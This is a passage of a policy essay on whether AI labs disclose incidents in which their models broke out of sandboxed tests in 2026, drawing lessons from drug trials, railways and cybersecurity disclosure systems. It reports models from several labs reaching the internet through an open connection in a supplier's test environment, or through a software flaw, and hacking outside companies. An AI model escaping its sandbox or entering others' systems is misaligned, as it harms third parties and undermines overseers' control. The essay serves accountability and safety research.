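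Google's seven weeks of silence fit the theory less well. Outsiders should have thought less of the company as its rivals came forward, but there is little sign that they did. TechSpot joked that Google "might have been feeling a bit superior" while the other labs were in the headlines. Perhaps few people knew which labs used Irregular, or perhaps readers thought only about the labs in the news. The theory assumes that people are suspicious of silence, and a lab can benefit from staying silent when they aren't.

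Irregular also had the evidence against Google, but its August post did not name the company. This may be because Irregular is a supplier that depends on its customers, whereas Hugging Face was a victim with good reason to announce the attack. The three companies whose systems Gemini had entered also knew, and none appears to have gone public.

Google may have judged correctly how the public would take the news. The headlines from McKay, TechSpot and The Straits Times all led with the three hacked companies, and none mentioned that the model had stopped. If a fairly mild incident gets that kind of coverage, a lab will see it as bad news and prefer to stay silent. But two of the three headlines also drew attention to the delay, which Google could have avoided by publishing in July.

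### What the theory leaves out

Lawsuits add a risk to disclosure that grows with the severity of the failure and the detail of the account, so Verrecchia's fixed cost does not capture it. Around the start of August, the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled that under the federal hacking law a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing". Mike Masnick of Techdirt points out that the hard part is deciding which person. A candid report on who set up a test, who saw the alerts and who let the test continue would help a court decide.

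However, silence does not protect a lab from every suit. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI companies faced new lawsuits over loss of control in November. One of these names Google and Meta alongside OpenAI and Anthropic and cites company leaders' warnings about the technology, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

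The threat of lawsuits also affects whether a lab looks for failures. In Dye's theory, a lab never loses by reviewing its records in private, since it can publish a good result and hide a bad one. In court, however, a lab that found a problem and did nothing is worse off than one that never knew. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against looking, and competition could not lead the lab to disclose failures it never found.

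Candour can also bring punishment that has little to do with how safe a lab is. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action after further details of the attack on Hugging Face came out in August. A lab that searches harder will usually find more incidents, and readers who only count them will rank it below one that hardly looked. Anthropic found its fourth case because it kept going through its records, while Google learned of its three from a supplier's notice and has not described a similar search. Their totals therefore can't show which company has the safer models.

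It is hard to say how much this punishment costs a lab. The day before Anthropic's public share offering, a statement that now has more than 1,000 signatories criticised the company for taking severe risks. (The Center for AI Safety led the statement and publishes the newsletter in which Hiscott and Hendrycks describe it.) The offering on 19 November still raised more than $81 billion, the most ever, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. Four published break-ins evidently did not scare investors away, but nobody knows how much Anthropic would have raised without them, and buyers may have cared mostly about its growth.

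The theory also treats disclosure as a choice between telling the whole truth and saying nothing, whereas real labs decide whom to tell, how much to tell and in what words. Google told the victims and reportedly the government, but not the public. Meta described its incident partly by saying there had been no sandbox escape and no sophisticated cyberattack, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). In the worked example, a lab with a result of 30 could publish a description that makes it sound like 60. Outsiders who expect this will discount every favourable account, including the accurate ones, so an honest lab gains less from publishing. Unravelling therefore depends on someone outside the lab being able to check what it publishes.

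## Do companies learn from their rivals' failures?

A lab's account of its own failure can make other labs safer only if people at those labs read it and change something. Learning from others' failures means a measurable change in an organisation's conduct or results after another organisation fails. Researchers have looked for such changes in several industries, and the best evidence comes from drug companies, which react to rivals' failures, especially those of their closest competitors. It is less clear that they react wisely, and nobody seems to have tested whether the way a company describes its failure affects what its rivals learn.

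### When a rival drops a drug

In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed 10,639 drug projects between 1997 and 2014, each testing one drug for one disease. All were in phase II trials, usually the first major test of whether a drug works in patients. Only about a third of such projects go on to the next phase. Companies have to register their trials publicly and usually announce when they drop a drug, so failures are hard to hide from competitors.

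Krieger measured how often companies ended their own projects in the two quarters after a rival dropped a related drug. The comparison was with projects of the same age, for the same disease, whose companies had received no such news. The result depended on what the two drugs had in common:

| The rival's failed drug | Change in the rate at which companies ended their own projects |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | Up 109% |
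| Different disease, same mechanism | Up 17% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No significant change |

Companies ended only about 1.2% of projects in an average quarter, so even the doubled rate was around 2.5%. The effect disappeared when Krieger combined all the rivals' failures, because failures of drugs with a different mechanism far outnumbered the rest. A researcher who had only counted rivals' failures would have wrongly concluded that drug companies don't respond to them.

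In 2018, for example, the company Incyte announced that its cancer drug had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a drug that worked the same way, and cited Incyte's failure in its explanation. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of its own drug of this type, which it had obtained by buying another company for $1.25 billion.

A rival's failure also gives companies a reason to continue, since it leaves more customers for them. Krieger found some sign of this in markets with few competitors, where companies became less likely to abandon a drug after a rival's drug with a different mechanism failed. But when the rival's drug used the same mechanism, its failure discouraged companies more than the prospect of extra customers encouraged them. Competition alone therefore doesn't prevent companies from learning from each other.

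Krieger's checks make it unlikely that drugs with the same mechanism simply failed at about the same time, without companies reacting to each other's results. Companies did not start ending projects before the rival's news came out, and the pattern was much the same among projects too young to have finished their first phase II trial.

Krieger estimated that without news of rivals' failures, the companies would have ended 129 fewer projects, or about 5%, and that the news redirected more than $2 billion of research money. The study can't establish whether the companies were right to stop, and some of the abandoned drugs might have worked. *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development*, which modelled how likely biotech companies' projects were to fail, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Companies' efforts to learn from competitors' prominent failures were not enough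 to improve their own prospects, and the companies paid too little attention to less prominent failures. The two results are compatible, because a company can react quickly to a rival's failure without getting any better at choosing drugs.

Drug companies and AI labs also have different incentives to learn from a rival's failure. A drug company that does so saves the cost of a trial, while an AI lab has to pay to search its own records and may find evidence that could be used against it in court.

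### Surgeons and railways

*Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) studied heart surgeons learning a new kind of bypass operation, in which the heart keeps beating. The data covered 6,516 operations by 71 surgeons in Massachusetts over ten years. An operation counted as a failure if the patient died in hospital afterwards, as about 3% did. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals, and general improvements over time.

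Surgeons did better after their colleagues at the same hospital had more failures. An increase of one standard deviation in colleagues' failures, a fairly typical difference, went with a 37.5% improvement in outcomes. This evidence is weak, however, because the result was statistically significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. Surgeons did worse after more failures of their own, by 76% per standard deviation.

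But a competing lab is more like another hospital than like a colleague, and failures at other hospitals had no significant effect. KC and colleagues included those failures only to rule out changes that affected all hospitals at once, and they had no record of what surgeons knew about one another's cases. Surgeons may hear about deaths at their own hospital but not about those at others. If that explains the result, publishing more about failures would help rivals learn from them.

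Some readers may also hesitate to rely on the paper because its third author is Francesca Gino. Harvard placed her on leave in 2023 and asked for the retraction of four of her other articles over concerns about data tampering, according to Many Co-Authors, a project by researchers who had worked with her. Gino has denied wrongdoing.

Railways resemble the labs more closely, because they are separate companies with similar equipment. Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, analysed the accident costs of the largest US freight railways from 1975 to 2001. When a railway's accident rate moved away from its target, the railway benefited less from its own experience and more from other railways' experience. A company whose safety record is close to its target may therefore be the least interested in other companies'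 accidents. Accident costs are a rough measure, since the same derailment costs far more in a town than in a desert, and they don't show how lessons passed from one railway to another.

In a later study, *My Accident or Yours?*, Dahlin and Baum (2025) distinguish four ways a railway can learn from accidents: analysing its own, copying what others did after theirs, adopting the recommendations of outside investigators, or following new regulations. Railways learned more from others' accidents than from their own, but they did so through investigators' recommendations and regulation. Dahlin and Baum conclude that failures are "too important to leave for organizations to learn from on their own". Some of this may be obedience more than learning, because a new rule can prevent accidents even at a railway where nobody has read about the crash that prompted it.

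### Rockets and car recalls

Two of the best-known studies in this field are mainly useful for their findings on companies' own failures. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) examined more than 4,600 rocket launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail later. The researchers estimated that after a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. These percentages come from a term for forgetting in a statistical model, and the researchers did not test what engineers remembered.

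Organisations learned little from near misses. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) gives Desai's example of two space shuttles. Insulation broke off Atlantis during a launch and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and there was little investigation. The next year, the same kind of breakage destroyed Columbia and killed its crew of seven, and investigators recommended 29 changes. Google reasoned about Gemini much as NASA had about Atlantis, seeing little to report because the model had stopped.

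Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, studied every recall by companies that sold passenger cars in the United States from 1966 to 1999. Carmakers that recalled cars voluntarily had fewer forced recalls afterwards than carmakers that the authorities had compelled to act. Haunschild and Rhee attribute this partly to shallower learning after forced recalls. Another possible reason is that a company that habitually recalls cars early leaves fewer recalls for the authorities to force, even if its cars are no better. If Haunschild and Rhee are right, a lab that chooses to search its records should learn more than one that confirms an incident because a journalist has called.

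Much of this research has a statistical problem. Krieger points to Bennett and Snyder's *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (2017), which showed that studies based on running totals of successes and failures give biased estimates of learning. For example, if a rocket maker fails five times in 50 launches, and all five failures come early by bad luck, a researcher who compares its later launches with its own average will find an improvement after the failures, even though the company has learned nothing. KC and colleagues also used running totals, but argue that a related bias is negligible in a series as long as theirs. Krieger looked instead at what companies did just after each piece of news, which is one reason to trust that study more than the others.

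### When is someone else's failure useful?

In the drug data, a shared technology mattered most. AI labs share much of their technology, and Irregular's customers shared even more because they used the same supplier's test environment.

Knowing the cause of a failure also matters, though less obviously. Krieger cites a study of drug projects at AstraZeneca in which about half of the safety failures in trials came from the drug's intended target in the body, and the other half from effects elsewhere. A rival whose drug acts on the same target has much more to fear in the first case. But the initial announcement may not reveal the cause, and detailed results can take years to appear or never appear. Some drug companies stopped their projects on the news of a failure alone, but they needed to know the cause to tell whether stopping was right. The railway results fit this, since outside investigators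 base their recommendations on causes.

Companies react less to rivals' failures when they are confident in their own projects. Krieger looked separately at 3,195 projects in phase III, the last and largest stage of trials, and found no reaction to rivals' failures in phase II. Krieger suggests that a company with a lot of favourable data of its own tends to see a failure elsewhere as "idiosyncratic", or peculiar to the rival. This is often reasonable for a drug in phase III, because the company has tested it more thoroughly. AI labs had much less reason to be confident in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's records had contained evidence of break-ins since January, but nobody there had looked for it.

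The number of failures matters most when a rival's project only loosely resembles the company's own. If the rival's drug was for another disease, companies reacted more strongly when several failures came close together, or when the rival gave up on several diseases at once. For the closest competitors, a single failure seems to have been enough to prompt a reaction. AI labs have publicly reported few serious incidents, so they will often have to act on one case. They also see only the failures that others choose to reveal. KC and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that organisations can draw wrong conclusions because they see too few failures.

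### How a contrast could stop someone from checking

Anthropic wrote in July that its incidents were "quite different" from OpenAI's. A contrast like this might discourage readers at other labs from looking for the same problem. One possible reason is that people tend to blame circumstances for their own failures, as companies do in their annual reports, but, according to attribution theory, blame other people's failures on a lack of ability or effort. In one experiment, observers rated basketball players who shot on a badly lit court as less capable than players on a well-lit one, even though the researchers had assigned the courts at random.

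An engineer who reads about a competitor's break-in may blame the competitor's carelessness for something that a shared supplier caused. If the engineer believes their own team is careful, there seems to be nothing to check, so they never find the evidence that would have changed their mind. A report that stresses how unusual the failure was makes this reasoning easier.

However, KC and colleagues used the same theory to predict the opposite. They reasoned that a surgeon who blames a colleague's death rate on technique will believe such deaths are avoidable and work harder to avoid them. In both predictions, people blame the person who failed. The predictions differ on whether the reader can imagine making the same mistake, and a contrast with a rival makes that harder.

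Krieger's model of how companies update their beliefs helps to show how large the effect could be. A company's confidence in a project is a weighted average of public and private information:

confidence = u × (public information) + (1 − u) × (private information)

The weight u is higher when the company has done less of its own testing. If a rival's failure lowers the public part by b points, the company's confidence falls by u × b points.

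Suppose a lab is 90% sure that its test environments are sealed, and would order a search if its confidence fell below 80%. It has done few checks of its own, so u is 0.8. It then reads a report that a rival's models got out of a sealed environment, which lowers the public part by 30 points. The lab's confidence falls by 0.8 × 30 = 24 points, to 66%, and it searches. If the report instead leads the lab to think the rival's case was unusual, and the public part falls by only 5 points, the lab's confidence falls by 4 points, to 86%, and it doesn't search.

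If the rival's case really was peculiar, 4 points is the right amount and a search would waste time. The contrast is harmful only when it makes two failures look less alike than they are.

None of these studies tests this directly. KC and colleagues did not measure whom surgeons blamed for a death, and they acknowledge that their data can't identify the mechanism behind their results. The closest test is one of Krieger's checks, which found no significant difference in rivals' reactions between failures that came with a press release and failures that did not. A company would put a flattering explanation in a press release, so perhaps such explanations have little influence on competitors. But Krieger did not compare the contents of the press releases. Drug companies can also look up a failed drug's mechanism in a database and judge its resemblance to their own drugs, whereas an AI lab has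 to rely much more on its rival's description.

### Did the AI labs learn from one another in 2026?

The clearest case of learning is Anthropic's search of its test records. OpenAI's disclosure prompted it, and Anthropic began it within two days.

A company that announces a failure soon after a rival does hasn't necessarily learned from the rival. Carmakers made 73% of their recalls in clusters, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *Study: Automakers Hold Recalls To Reduce Negative Attention*, which reports on an analysis of 3,117 recalls from 1966 to 2013. The first company in a cluster suffered a 67% larger stock-price penalty than those that followed soon after. Some of the followers may have already known about their faults and waited for another carmaker to announce a recall first. Anthropic says it found the break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure, which would mean it had not been waiting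 in this way. Nothing public contradicts this, though the dates come from Anthropic itself.

After OpenAI described models that used an unknown software flaw to get out of isolation, Anthropic looked for any sign that Claude had reached the internet, by any route, from a test that should have been sealed. If it had looked only for unknown flaws, it would have missed all three incidents, because Claude had used a connection that was already open. Anthropic could report this difference from OpenAI only because it had first assumed that the two companies might have the same problem. A lab that reads about a rival's failure should probably search for the same result before looking for the same cause.

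Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and within days Irregular was telling other labs about similar cases. OpenAI's disclosure seems to have led, through a competitor and a supplier, to the discovery of break-ins by Meta's and Google's models and another by one of OpenAI's own. As with the railways, much of the learning passed through a third party, but Irregular was hardly a neutral investigator, since it was responsible for the test environment.

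In its July post, Anthropic twice urged other labs to carry out similar reviews. No lab appears to have said that it began one in response, so there is little evidence that the appeal worked. Irregular's notices probably had more effect, since each lab received one about a specific case of its own.

By September, Anthropic had also built tests that recreate parts of other companies' incidents, including one inspired by the attack on Hugging Face. It admitted that it had never before tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits. The new tests are evidence against the simplest worry about Anthropic's July comparison, which was that its own staff would believe it and ignore OpenAI's failure. They don't show how the comparison affected readers at other labs. Anthropic has changed its testing, but it will take longer to find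 out whether the change prevents any incidents.

However, one supplier's fault reached the public as four labs' separate stories over seven weeks. Constantin writes that the press had for months treated the cases as a string of breakouts by different models, although The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, had linked three of them to Irregular in August. Readers at other labs who thought the failures were independent may have paid too little attention to their own suppliers.

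The stories came out separately, but the harm from this was probably limited. Nobody has identified a lab that checked less, or later, because of it. By the end of July, each of the four labs knew of at least one case of its own, and Anthropic had already named the supplier and described the open connection in its post.

### What would show that framing matters?

The events of 2026 are good evidence that a disclosure can trigger a search. They don't show whether flattering comparisons reduce learning, because nobody knows what the other labs would have done if Anthropic had left out its comparison.

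An experiment could test whether listing how a failure differs from a rival's discourages engineers from checking for related weaknesses. Researchers would give security engineers the same incident report, but a randomly chosen half would get a version that ends with such a list. Each engineer would then review the records of a fictional company in which the researchers had planted a related weakness. If the list discourages checking, fewer of the engineers who read it should find the weakness. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 45% in the share who find it, at the usual 5% significance threshold, the researchers would need about 350 engineers across the two groups. A third group could read a version that lists what the two failures have in common, which might make engineers search more.

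Real disclosures are harder to compare. Labs presumably stress differences most when their incidents really do differ, and rivals would then be right to react less. Researchers would have to match disclosures by how serious the failures were and how similar the labs' systems are, as Krieger did with drugs. They would also need to know when each lab began a search after a rival's disclosure and what it found, even if it found nothing. Drug trials leave a public record of most of these steps. The four labs provide one case, in which Anthropic published the start date of its search and the number of records it searched.

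## How does cybersecurity get rivals to share failures?

Software makers compete as hard as AI labs do, yet they tell one another about flaws and attacks every day. They do so partly out of goodwill, but mostly because of arrangements that the security industry and the US government have set up since the late 1990s. These arrangements either take the decision to disclose away from the company at fault or make disclosure less damaging to it.

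### The same form for every maker's flaw

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately and publishes after an agreed time, ideally once a patch is ready. The finder is often an outsider who will publish eventually, so the maker can influence the timing but can't count on keeping the flaw secret. If the maker doesn't answer, or if the flaw affects several makers' products, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after it first contacts the maker, whether or not a patch is ready.

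Most published flaws also get a number from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that the nonprofit MITRE has run since 1999 with US government money. Each record lists the affected product and versions, describes the flaw in a few sentences and links to further details. Microsoft, Google and volunteer projects all use the same format, which has no field for comparing a flaw with a competitor's.

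Companies can still frame flaws to their advantage in public statements. In January 2018, researchers from Google and several universities disclosed three related flaws in computer processors, known as Spectre and Meltdown. Intel said that reports describing the flaws as unique to its products were incorrect. AMD, its main rival, said there was "near zero risk" to its own processors. But each flaw had its own CVE number, which made such claims easy to check because customers could ask AMD about the flaws one at a time. About a week later, AMD confirmed that two of the three applied to its processors.

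CERT/CC's public notes also list each maker as "affected", "not affected" or "unknown". A maker that hasn't replied is listed as unknown, so readers can see that it is silent. AI labs had nothing like this in 2026. A single record of the open internet connection in Irregular's tests, with a line for each customer, would have shown from early August that Google had not yet said anything. But whoever compiled it would have needed to know who the customers were, and Irregular never published a list.

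The CVE system has weaknesses that would matter for AI too. Large makers assign the CVE numbers for flaws in their own products, so they have some say over what counts as a flaw. Until 2024, Microsoft generally didn't number flaws in its cloud services that it could fix without customers' help. It then began to number the critical ones, and Google's cloud business followed a few months later. Most AI models also run on their developers' servers, so a lab could use the same reasoning to leave nearly every flaw unrecorded.

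A CVE record also covers only the product. An engineer can learn from it what was wrong, in which version and how to fix it, but not how long the company took to notice or which warnings it ignored. Simple counts of CVE numbers can also make diligent companies look worse, as counts of AI incidents do.

The system also depends on public money. In April 2025, MITRE's contract to run CVE came within a day of lapsing before the government extended it. NIST, the US standards institute, used to routinely add context such as severity scores to the records, but now does so for only some. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, blames lower government staffing and funding, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

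### Does publication make companies fix things faster?

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora and colleagues used records of flaws from the early 2000s to test whether public disclosure speeds up patching. At any given moment, a software maker that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so once the flaw was public. If makers had a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, for example, half of the flaws would be patched within 69 days. At 2.5% a day, half would be patched within about 27 days. Makers also responded faster to severe flaws, and more slowly when someone other than CERT disclosed the flaw, which suggests that a respected publisher adds pressure.

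Another paper from the same year, *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities*, by Arora, Chris Forman and two colleagues, studied flaws that several software makers shared. Makers patched faster when more of their direct rivals had the same flaw, and when more companies in other markets had it. One likely reason is that the first company to release a patch reveals the flaw to everyone, which leaves the others exposed and looking slow. Competition helps safety here, but only because the companies know that they share the problem and that customers can compare their responses.

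Neither study shows that immediate publication is best. Attackers read disclosures too, and users have little protection from a flaw that has no patch. That is the reason for giving makers time to fix a flaw before it is published, and companies have mostly disagreed about how much time to give.

### Project Zero, a competitor with a clock

Google founded Project Zero in 2014 to look for unknown flaws in widely used software, including its competitors' products. When the team finds a flaw, it sends the software's maker a full technical description and a 90-day deadline. Under the policy in Google Project Zero (2019), if the maker releases a fix by the deadline, the report becomes public 30 days after the fix, which gives users time to install it. Otherwise, the report becomes public at the deadline. The maker knows from the start that it can't keep the flaw secret by ignoring the report.

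Microsoft objected in January 2015 when Google published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft patched it. Microsoft had told Google that it would release the patch on its regular monthly date, 13 January, and had asked Google to wait, but Google's 90-day deadline ran out first. Chris Betz of Microsoft's security response centre wrote that the decision "feels less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'", and that customers might suffer for it.

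Microsoft was right that two days' delay would not have hurt Google and might have protected people. But if Google decided case by case which companies deserved more time, every decision about a competitor would look like a favour or an attack. Google addressed the complaint the next month by adding a grace period of up to 14 days for any company that had already scheduled a patch, which would have covered the Windows case.

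Even with a fixed rule, Google has a commercial interest in disclosing rivals' flaws. A reader commenting on the Schneier on Security blog post *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) pointed out that Google benefits whenever it reduces confidence in its competitors' products. The reader also said that about half of the flaws then listed under the new policy were in Google's own products, and argued that holding Google to the same standard was critical to Project Zero's credibility.

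Google has also published comparisons that flatter it. In *A Walk Through Project Zero Metrics* (2022), Ryan Schoen reported that Microsoft took an average of 83 days to release fixes for flaws Project Zero reported between 2019 and 2021, while Apple took 69 and Google 44. Google's staff had chosen which products to examine, and some products are harder to patch than others. But the individual reports are public and dated, so Microsoft could check the figures and dispute them. When Anthropic listed ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's, outsiders could not check the parts that depended on unpublished transcripts.

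Schoen also found that the average time to a fix across all makers fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. Deadlines may have helped, but there was no comparison group without a deadline, and companies may have been getting faster anyway.

In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it also announces each report within a week of sending it. The announcement names the maker, the product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days end (SecurityWeek). The aim is to help companies that build the maker's code into their own products, because they often receive a fix late or don't know there is one to ask for. In Google's post on the change, Willis (2025) promised that the team would publish no technical details before the deadline and called the announcement "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Willis admitted that it might bring some makers unwelcome attention without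 benefiting anyone downstream, but argued that having one simple rule for all justified this drawback.

By early November 2026, Google Project Zero's public *Reporting Transparency* list included several flaws that the team had reported to Apple on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. In Dye's theory, companies can hide bad news because outsiders aren't sure whether there is any. The early notice removes that doubt without revealing anything that would help an attacker.

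Researchers have also applied this approach to the software around AI models. According to Google Cloud, a Google research team found and fixed flaws in Vertex AI, the company's platform for building AI applications. The team then found similar flaws in the system that another large cloud provider's customers use to adapt models, and reported them privately. Google said it was "essential that we normalize the discussion of AI vulnerability research". Google could use its own mistake to find a competitor's because its researchers could use the competitor's product like any other customer.

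### Sharing within a closed group

Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) deal with rivalry by limiting the audience. The US government began to encourage them in 1998, and industries such as banking, electricity and aviation now have their own. Members tell one another about attacks they have seen, including attacks that succeeded. Most centres label each message with the Traffic Light Protocol, an international standard that sets out who may see it:

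| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it |
| Amber, strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| Amber | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need it |
| Green | The recipient's wider community, such as the whole industry, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

The financial centre also lets members report anonymously, so a bank can describe a break-in without telling its competitors which bank it was. Customers and journalists do not see the reports, so members have little to gain from flattering descriptions. But outsiders cannot check whether the reports are accurate or what members did about the break-ins.

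Economists began to study the centres soon after their creation. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn modelled companies that each decide how much to spend on security. Sharing lets a company reach the same level of security for less money, so all of them can gain. But each company would rather receive the others' information than pay for its own or share what it has. Without some incentive to contribute, companies break their agreement to share and the industry spends too little on security.

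Suppose two companies each learn of one failure a month. Each gains 10 points from hearing about the other's failure and loses 4 from describing its own, because of the legal risk and embarrassment. If both share, each gains 6 points. But a company that stays silent while the other shares gains all 10. If the other company is silent, sharing loses 4 points and silence loses none. So in any single month, silence is the better choice whatever the other company does.

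Now suppose a centre expels any member that holds back. Let d be the value of a point next month compared with a point today. A company that always shares can expect

6 + 6d + 6d² + … = 6 ÷ (1 − d)

while one that holds back gets 10 points once and then nothing. Sharing is worth more as long as d is above 0.4, which is the cost of sharing divided by its benefit (4 ÷ 10). If anonymity cuts the cost to 2 points, the threshold falls to 0.2, so even quite short-sighted companies would share.

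Expelling members for withholding failures only works if the other members notice, and they usually can't tell a company that hides its failures from one that has had none. AI labs have the same problem. Anonymity would also protect labs less than it protects banks, because there are so few labs that members could often guess who wrote a report.

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005), by Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose, is more optimistic. In this model, better security raises customers' demand, and sharing encourages companies to invest more in security, whereas in Gordon and colleagues' model they invest less. Sharing is most beneficial when the companies' products are close substitutes and competition is therefore strongest. One reason is that companies whose customers care about security have less need to compete on price. The model does include a downside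 to sharing, such as losing customers if the information leaks.

The two papers differ mainly on what security does for a company. Gordon and colleagues treat it as protection against losses, which a company can buy more cheaply with its rivals' help. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, security also attracts customers to the whole market. AI labs arguably fit the second model better, since one lab's incident can put customers off AI agents in general. But neither model covers failures that harm outsiders and leave the company mostly unhurt, and a lab may have little commercial reason to share information about those. Both papers are also theoretical and don't measure what members of real information-sharing centres shared.

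### The law that protects sharing

Companies in the United States also worry that sharing information with competitors could get them sued. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, unrelated to the agency with the same initials) limits their liability, including under antitrust law, for sharing signs of an attack with the government or one another. CRS, the research service of the US Congress, explains that Congress passed the law after discussing with companies and others what protection they would need to share. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* adds that the public can't obtain the shared information through freedom-of-information requests, and that companies don't lose legal privileges, such as the confidentiality of their lawyers' advice, by sharing it.

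The law protects companies from liability for sharing information about a failure, but not from liability for the failure itself. A bank can't be sued for telling other banks how someone broke in, but its customers can still sue it over the break-in. This division is sensible because it removes a reason to stay silent while leaving companies liable for carelessness.

The law's future has been uncertain since it expired on 30 September 2025. Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, once retroactively, in an act President Trump signed on 3 February 2026 (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal, insisting that it include a provision to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections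 to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The latest renewal expires on 11 December 2026, and a spending bill introduced in the House on 8 December would briefly extend the law again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

Daniel told Roll Call that the lapses had not caused "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty had possibly discouraged organisations that were thinking of starting. Existing members may rely more on trust built over years than on the statute. They may also have expected Congress to restore the protection retroactively, as it did, so permanently ending the law could do more harm than the lapses did. AI labs have hardly begun to share, so the possible effect on newcomers is more relevant to them.

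Daniel thinks the law's definitions could already cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but would like Congress to add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on a competitor's outputs. Those attacks still come from outsiders, and it is less clear that the law would protect a lab that told its rivals how its own model had misbehaved without being attacked.

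### A board that corrected Microsoft's account

In each of these systems, a company still writes the account of how it handled its own failure. The US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to have someone else write that account. Its members came from government agencies and private companies. The board reviewed major incidents to draw lessons, roughly as the National Transportation Safety Board does with plane crashes, but it couldn't compel anyone to give evidence.

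The US Cyber Safety Review Board's most important report concerned Microsoft. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They had obtained a cryptographic key that Microsoft created in 2016, and used it to forge proof that they were legitimate users. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, because of an alert its own staff had written.

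On 6 September 2023, Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers had probably got the key. Microsoft said that a computer had crashed in 2021, that a copy of its memory had accidentally included the key, and that the hackers had later found the copy through an engineer's account. This explanation made the theft look like bad luck, the result of several unlikely errors in a row. But Microsoft had no evidence that the copy had contained the key. It told the board in November that the post was inaccurate, but didn't correct it until 12 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked whether it intended to.

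The board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) came out three weeks later. It concluded that nobody knew how the hackers had obtained the key, and moved the blame to decisions within the company. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after a replacement caused an outage, and had no automatic alert for old keys still in use. The board described "a cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors" and a security culture that needed an overhaul. In June 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report.

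This resembles Anthropic's explanation in 2026, which also first blamed unlucky circumstances and later something inside the company. Anthropic corrected itself in about six weeks, whereas Microsoft needed six months and an outside body. The correction mattered a good deal to other companies because it changed what a cloud provider would have checked, from its crash files after the September post to the age of its keys after the board's report.

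The board had to manage rivalry among its own members. Its deputy chair was Heather Adkins, the Google executive who in 2026 defended the company's silence about Gemini, but for the Microsoft review Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, served as acting deputy chair. The board also asked Google, Amazon and Oracle how they protected their keys, and used their answers to judge what Microsoft could have done. After the report came out, Google cited it in marketing that presented its office software as more secure. A neutral report doesn't stop competitors from exploiting a failure, but someone else has checked the findings they use, and Microsoft's customers could read the same findings.

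The board ended in January 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees on the new administration's first day. The board was then investigating how Chinese hackers had got into American telephone networks. An executive order had created it, so no statute protected it. Critics had complained that the board could not demand documents and that people from the industry were judging their own competitors. Those complaints are fair, but the Microsoft review is evidence that a board without legal powers can still get a large company to correct its account if the company knows that a public report is coming.

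### Telling investors

In July 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted a rule that compels listed companies to report material cybersecurity incidents. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and the company must report it within four business days of deciding that it is material. The report must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company, but can leave out technical details that would hinder the response.

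Companies have often complied by saying very little. In January 2024, Microsoft reported that Russian hackers had read the email of some of its senior staff, and said in the same filing that the incident had not had a material impact. So many companies filed similar reports that in May 2024 an SEC official, Erik Gerding, asked them to use a different heading for incidents they had not found to be material. The law firm Paul Hastings found that fewer than 10% of the filings from roughly the first year described the material impact in any detail.

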